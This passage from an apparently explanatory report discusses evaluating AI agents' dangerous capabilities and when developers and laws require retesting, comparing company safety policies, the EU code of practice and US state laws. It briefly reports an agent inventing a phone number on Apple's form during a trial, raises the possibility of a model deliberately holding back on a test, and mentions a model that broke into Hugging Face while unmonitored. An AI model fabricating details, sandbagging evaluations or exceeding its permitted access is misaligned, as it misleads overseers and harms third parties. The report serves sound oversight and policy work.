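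In the first trial, Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and get it published in Apple's App Store. The agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, prepared the paperwork and submitted it in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People intervened five times, but only once because of a mistake by the agent, which lost track of its login details. The trial cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on building and submitting the app. Most of the rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had replied. The logs also showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's form, which a pass-or-fail score would not have revealed.

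Kapoor and colleagues told the agent that it was being evaluated. They reasoned, correctly, that success demonstrates an ability whether or not the model knows about the test. But a failure would not have shown whether the model was holding back. They recommend stating in advance what a success would prove, rehearsing the evaluation, monitoring it live, recording every human intervention, and publishing the logs and costs.

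A single run cannot show how reliable an agent is or rank it against another, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, and it cannot rule out a dangerous capability. Testers also cannot let an agent attack real companies without their consent. But the definition also covers long, closely observed projects inside a sandbox, such as an Anthropic experiment in which agents built a C compiler for about $20,000. Testers could use the same approach to have an expert and an agent work together on a simulated network. A few such runs would give a first indication of how much models could help a human attacker on Zero Energy, which AISI did not measure.

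## When a model must be tested again: company policies and law

Even a well-designed evaluation's results eventually stop applying, so developers and governments need rules about when to test again. Each rule has a trigger, an event that makes a new evaluation due. A trigger is useful only if it is tied to whatever made the old result unreliable.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
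| New model | Greater ability from training | New tools, better methods and lower prices for models already in use |
| Set increase in training computation | Growing ability before release | Gains that need little training, such as a better scaffold |
| Elapsed time | Gradual change of any kind | Sudden change, until the next date |
| New tool or scaffold | Abilities that the developer's own tools bring out | Scaffolds that outsiders build without the developer knowing |
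| Price fall | Attackers who can now afford more attempts | Better methods at the same price |
| Incident | Dangers that nobody thought to test for | Misuse that nobody detects |

If a model is tested every six months, a change that comes at a random time goes untested for three months on average. An incident can reveal a danger sooner, but only after something has gone wrong. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, the company was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do.

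A rule about when to retest a model also has to require an up-to-date test, because retesting does not help if the developer reuses a saturated or contaminated one.

### What the companies' policies require

Anthropic has moved from fixed triggers for testing to periodic risk reports, according to the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026. From October 2024, the policy required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "Effective Compute" or six months of accumulated improvements made after the main training. Before that, the interval was three months.

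Effective compute combines the computation used in training with gains in algorithmic efficiency. Doubling both the computation and the efficiency would count as a fourfold increase. The policy uses ninefold growth a year as an illustration, and at that rate a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months (12 × log 4 / log 9).

Version 3.0 (February 24, 2026) replaced this schedule. Under version 3.4, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report "every 3-6 months" covering all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If the company concludes that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, the analysis is due within 30 days.

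Each Risk Report must include evaluation results for the models it covers, but the policy does not expressly require Anthropic to rerun old tests. A new scaffold for an existing model does not trigger the separate analysis either. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that three to six months is a long time when new models appear about every two months, but accepts that the separate analyses reduce this problem. thezvi also objects that the policy has no mechanism that automatically stops a release.

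Version 3.4 includes price in one threshold. A model can reach the threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost "within a factor of 5". Suppose a model could do all their work at eight times their cost. Halving its price would reduce that to four times their cost and take the model over the threshold, even though its abilities had not changed.

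OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated April 15, 2025, comes closer to naming a new scaffold as a trigger. It covers new frontier models, agentic systems that substantially advance capability, and "any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model". Its examples include allowing users to fine-tune the model, releasing its weights and adding significant new features. A change counts only if it makes the existing report on capabilities or safeguards "no longer reasonably applicable".

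These rules apply only if the deployment could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks the existing safeguards do not address. A new tool for a model already rated High might therefore not need a new test unless it could bring the model to Critical. The framework sets no fixed interval for retesting, though OpenAI says it watches for better elicitation techniques and reassesses its evaluations as needed. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework.

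Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1 (April 17, 2026), requires a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external release, though low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, may be exempt. A later version needs another full assessment only if it has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and these could undermine the case that its risks are acceptable. To decide whether one is needed, the company checks versions of the model after further training, using information such as size and general benchmark scores.

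Google DeepMind tries to allow for new scaffolds in advance. It aims to test models with the scaffolding and computation that people are likely to use with them, and it sets "alert thresholds" meant to give warning before a model becomes dangerous. It may test more often if progress is too fast for this safety buffer. The approach works if the company predicts future scaffolds well, but an unexpectedly good one could appear without a new model version to prompt a check. A review of the policy, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, also criticizes the policy for relying on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

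### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, who can comply by following a voluntary code of practice. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules took effect on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Independent experts led the drafting of the code's safety and security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces.

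The chapter requires "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Testers must at least match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model, and they must match the model's "expected use context", including equivalent scaffolds or tools. That context includes products the developer is planning or considering, and known uses of similar models unless the developer can rule out a similar use of its own model. A developer that plans to sell a coding agent therefore cannot rely on a test of the model in a simple chat window.

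The code also sets out when an assessment has expired. A developer must update its Model Report, the document that justifies releasing the model, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" that justification. The examples include:

- further training, additional tools or more computation when the model runs
- changes in how people use the model or build it into other systems
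- serious incidents or near misses, including those involving a similar model
- new evaluation methods, or developments that make the old tests a poor guide to real use

If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish the update and a full risk assessment before offering the changed model. It can reuse parts of the old assessment that still apply. For other changes, it has "a reasonable amount of time" to do both.

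Developers must also update the report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if they will release a more capable model within a month, if the model is similarly safe to one that has already passed, or if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed. Affordances are what the model's circumstances allow it to do, which depends on factors such as the tools and computing power it can use.

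OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its compliance document from May 2026, describes the last exception more loosely. It requires no update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, and does not mention affordances. A new tool changes a model's affordances even when its weights stay the same. Under the code, the exception would then no longer apply, but under OpenAI's wording the company might still claim it. However, the document only summarizes OpenAI's practice, and it separately lists riskier integrations as a possible reason for an update.

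### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of one. Large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments in this report. The law leaves it to them to explain how they decide whether a modification is substantial.

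New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), by the news site The Paypers. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

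None of these duties expressly begins when a developer gives an existing model a new scaffold. A scaffold could trigger one indirectly if the developer counts it as a substantial modification or has promised a new test in its published framework. OpenAI's framework for California, the Frontier Governance Framework, says only that OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter tests when it updates a model or has reason to think the risk has materially changed. It has a firmer rule on updating Model Reports, but that rule covers only models subject to the EU's AI Act.

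### One model from January to July

Suppose a developer tests and releases its most capable model in January 2027. Without changing the weights, it adds an agent tool in April that makes the model better at hacking, then halves the model's price in July. The table shows invented results for one target, assuming an attacker with $1,000 makes independent attempts.

| Month | Cost per attempt | Success rate per attempt | Attempts for $1,000 | Chance of at least one success |
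|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | $100 | 2% | 10 | 18% |
| April | $100 | 6% | 10 | 46% |
| July | $50 | 6% | 20 | 71% |

By July, the attacker's chance is almost four times what it was in January. The next table shows what each set of rules would require if the versions described above stayed in force and the company had published its last report in January. It also includes Anthropic's 2024 rule for comparison.

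| Rule | April: new tool | July: half the price |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Nothing yet | Full assessment, because six months of improvements have accumulated |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No separate analysis for the tool | New Risk Report due by July, with no express duty to rerun tests |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | New test if the tool makes the old report inapplicable and could take the model to a new threshold | Nothing |
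| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | New assessment if the company treats the change as a new version with material gains | Nothing, unless it decides its safety buffer is too small |
| EU code | Full assessment before the tool's release, if the tool materially undermines the January justification | Six-month update due if there was none in April |
| California, SB 53 | New report if the developer considers the model substantially modified | Nothing |

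New York's law would require an incident report if the tool led to a critical incident, but the duties described above would not require a new test in either month. Illinois's first audits would come in 2028, too late to affect either decision.

The EU code is the most likely to cover the tool. Even if the developer decides in April that the tool is harmless, the developer cannot claim in July that the model's affordances are unchanged, so it needs one of the other exceptions to avoid an update.

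The price cut is easier to miss. If the developer updates its report in April, the next six-month date is in October, when it could argue that nothing relevant has changed because the code does not list price as a trigger. A regulator could reply that cheaper use gives people access to more computing power, which the code includes among a model's affordances. The code does not settle whether a price cut is a relevant change.

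If the testers recorded success rates and token use, they can recalculate what an attacker could afford after a price fall, as in the example. They need new runs only if the attacker could now afford longer attempts than any in the original tests.

### Models that nobody can recall

Retesting protects people only if the developer can act on the result. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can remove a tool, add safeguards or withdraw the model. It loses that control when it publishes the weights, because people can keep copies, fine-tune them and run them in any scaffold. A later test can still warn defenders and inform the next release.

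A test can prevent access to a model's weights only before they are released, so the test has to allow for everything people may do with them later. OpenAI's framework says testers should fine-tune the model if the company plans to release its weights.

An open model also needs a much larger safety margin. Suppose a 40-hour time horizon is dangerous and better methods double an existing model's horizon each year. A developer that retests every six months needs a margin of a factor of about 1.4 (the square root of 2), so it should act at 28 hours. If people will use an open model for three years, the margin is a factor of 8, and the developer should not release the weights of a model with a horizon above five hours. The doubling rate is invented, but the margin grows exponentially with the time the test has to cover.

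Companies differ on whether open-weight releases of models with dangerous capabilities can be acceptable. For models that reach its thresholds, Google DeepMind allows publication if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". If a model could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that its developer show that neither use nor theft of the model would make catastrophic harm by small groups significantly more likely. thezvi thinks an open-weight model presumably could not meet that standard.

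### How often to retest

The case for frequent retesting is strongest for closed models whose tools change often. The developer can still respond to a bad result, and new tools can make a model more dangerous even if its weights stay the same. Frequent tests also allow smaller safety margins, so fewer harmless models face restrictions.

The main objection to frequent testing is that it can make the tests worse. When Anthropic had a three-month testing interval, it finished one round of evaluations three days late because its staff were improving their elicitation, according to its policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026). Some of the tests still lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or choosing the best of several answers. The company found that the schedule made teams prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods, and it doubled the interval.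 Its account is evidence that three months was too short for its staff at the time, but a company could also respond by hiring more testers.

The EU code, however, suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, which is about a third of a three-month interval and nearly half of the two months between releases that thezvi describes. Testers are also scarce. The code requires outside evaluators for most new models, but lets a developer proceed without them if it searches early and finds nobody qualified. A public call open for 20 business days can count as a search. A developer that proceeds without outside evaluators must allow for the extra uncertainty. Governments need these experts too. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's page, the chairs who led the code's drafting urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and to recruit more as the UK's AI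 Security Institute does, with higher pay and faster hiring.

One compromise is to run a quick automated check after every change and a full evaluation only when the check finds a difference. The EU code and Google DeepMind's framework both use versions of this. It reserves scarce experts for the cases that need them, but the quick check has to be sensitive to the change. Moving GPT-5 to a better scaffold barely raised its score on short security puzzles but nearly tripled it on a live network. A developer that checked only the puzzles would have seen no reason for a full evaluation. The check therefore needs to run the new scaffold on at least a few long tasks, even if it then takes longer.
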